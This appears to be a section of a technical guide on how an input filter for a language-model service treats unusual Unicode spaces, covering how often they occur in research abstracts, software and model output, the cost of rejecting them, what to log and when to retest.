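### How often ordinary text contains unusual spaces

In Czuma's random sample of 4,000 English-language research articles from 2024, 27.2% of the abstracts contained a no-break, thin, hair or narrow no-break space. Thin spaces appeared in 17% of the abstracts and no-break spaces in 15%. The study tracked only those four characters, so the share with any of the 16 variants may be higher.

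A rule that rejects every space variant would therefore refuse more than a quarter of these abstracts. If a researcher pasted five random abstracts into a message, the system would refuse it about 80% of the time. The rule would refuse about 27% of the abstracts from PubMed and 16% of those from Semantic Scholar, but these four spaces would not cause it to refuse any from OpenAlex.

Chat messages probably contain fewer unusual spaces than professionally typeset abstracts, but nobody appears to have published a rate for chat. A developer can measure it by running the filter in a mode that counts the characters without changing the text.

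Software also inserts these spaces into everyday text. Version 72 of ICU, a library that many programs use to format dates and numbers, began putting narrow no-break and thin spaces into dates. This broke websites that expected ordinary spaces, so Firefox and Safari's engine changed them back to ordinary spaces, according to a Mozilla code-change note and WebKit's *Replace narrow no-break space and thin space with normal space* (2023). A bug report at OpenJDK, which develops Java, describes the same problem in US times, which since Java 20 have had a narrow no-break space before "AM" or "PM". The reporter points out that users can't type this character on a normal keyboard or see the difference, so showing them a correct example doesn't help.

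Java's developers solved the problem by letting one kind of space match another when a program reads a date in lenient mode (Sato, 2024, *Loose matching of space separators in the lenient date/time parsing mode*).

### Unusual spaces written by language models

Language models also produce these characters. In 2025, Rumi Technologies reported narrow no-break spaces in text from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, particularly in longer texts such as essays. Some people took them for a deliberate watermark. According to Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks*, OpenAI told Rumi that they were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning", a training method that rewards a model for good answers. Aragon Research considers their regular placement a sign that they were not random. But a pattern learned in training would also be regular, so the placement doesn't show whether OpenAI intended the spaces.

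Users later reported the same character from GPT-5. *GPT-5 (non-reasoning) outputs U+202F (narrow no-break space) instead of normal spaces*, a post by Patrik on OpenAI's user forum, describes it appearing in headings, table headers and sometimes ordinary prose, and making text look cramped in several Mac programs. Another user with the same problem added a prompt instruction not to use the character. These are individual reports with no counts, and OpenAI doesn't respond in the thread. There appears to be no published rate for any model released in 2026.

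Even an occasional U+202F in a model's output matters for filtering, because output often becomes input. A user may paste an answer into a new chat and ask for a shorter version, or one model may pass its output to another. A rule that rejects every space variant would then block text that the service generated.

### Who a reject-everything rule would affect

| Ordinary input | Unusual space | Can the user fix it? |
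|---|---|---|
| Abstract pasted from a journal | thin or no-break | only by finding and retyping gaps that look normal |
| French number with a unit | narrow no-break | yes, but the line may then break in the wrong place |
| Japanese message | ideographic | not easily; the space bar may produce the same character again |
| Mongolian word with a suffix | narrow no-break | not without damaging the word |
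| Time copied from a Java program | narrow no-break | yes, once the user knows where it is |
| Answer copied from a language model | narrow no-break | yes, but the next answer may contain it again |

Some of these users would have almost every message refused. Gillam (2023) reported that Unicode's French formatting data mistakenly included an ordinary space beside the narrow no-break space between a number and "kcal". The narrow no-break space was intended, so correct French text would trigger the rule.

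Treating space variants as evidence of an attack would not work much better. Suppose 5% of normal messages contain one and 1 message in 10,000 is an attack that uses one. In 100,000 messages, the system would flag about 5,000 normal messages and 10 attacks, so only about 1 flagged message in 500 would be an attack. Mapping the variants to ordinary spaces protects the model from those 10 attacks without refusing the normal messages.

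### What to log

Each time the filter finds an unusual space or a deletion character, it should record:

- the code point, written as U+00A0 or U+0008, since the character itself may be invisible in the log
- its position in the original text, counted in code points
- its source, such as the chat page, the API, a particular file parser or a tool
- the treatment, and the version of the filter that applied it

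For the no-break space in "Pay 500 euros by Friday", the record could be:

```json
{"code_point": "U+00A0", "position": 7, "source": "docx upload",
 "treatment": "map to U+0020", "filter_version": "2.3"}
```

The position is zero-based, as in Python. JavaScript normally counts most emoji as two units, so a web page and a Python server can give different positions for the same character.

These records contain none of the user's words, so a developer can keep them longer than the messages. They also make unexpected changes easier to trace. A sudden rise in U+202F characters from one tool, just before "AM" or "PM", probably comes from a software update, but the first backspace character to arrive from the chat page is worth investigating.

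### When to test again

| Change | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | it may react differently to the characters the filter keeps | answer comparison |
| New tokenizer | it may normalise or split the text differently | token numbers, then answers |
| New Unicode version | a character may gain or lose the White_Space property | text comparison, with a newly generated list |
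| New file parser | the same file may produce different spaces | text comparison on stored files |
| New display | a character may become visible or disappear | a check of what users see |

Upgrading the software a filter runs on can change which characters it matches. For example, Python's `unicodedata` module uses the Unicode version that came with that release of Python, which `unicodedata.unidata_version` shows.

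The way text displays can change without any action by the developer. Emmanuel P (2017) reported in *Narrow no-break space has no width on recent Safari and iOS* that the narrow no-break space had lost its width in Safari 10.1 and 11. Two words separated by it would have appeared joined on the screen, although the stored text had not changed.

Most of these checks can run automatically. Browser makers share a test that formats a date in the US style and fails if the result contains U+202F (WPT, *Web Compatibility requirements for implementation-defined locale-specific JavaScript APIs*, 2023). A developer can write equally short tests for each character and input route and run them before every release.

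Tests of a hosted model also need to run on a regular schedule, because the provider can change the software behind the model without changing its name. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI warns of small differences over time and provides a field, `system_fingerprint`, to help developers track them. Where a provider supplies such a field, the test program can save its value with each answer and repeat the answer comparison when the value changes.
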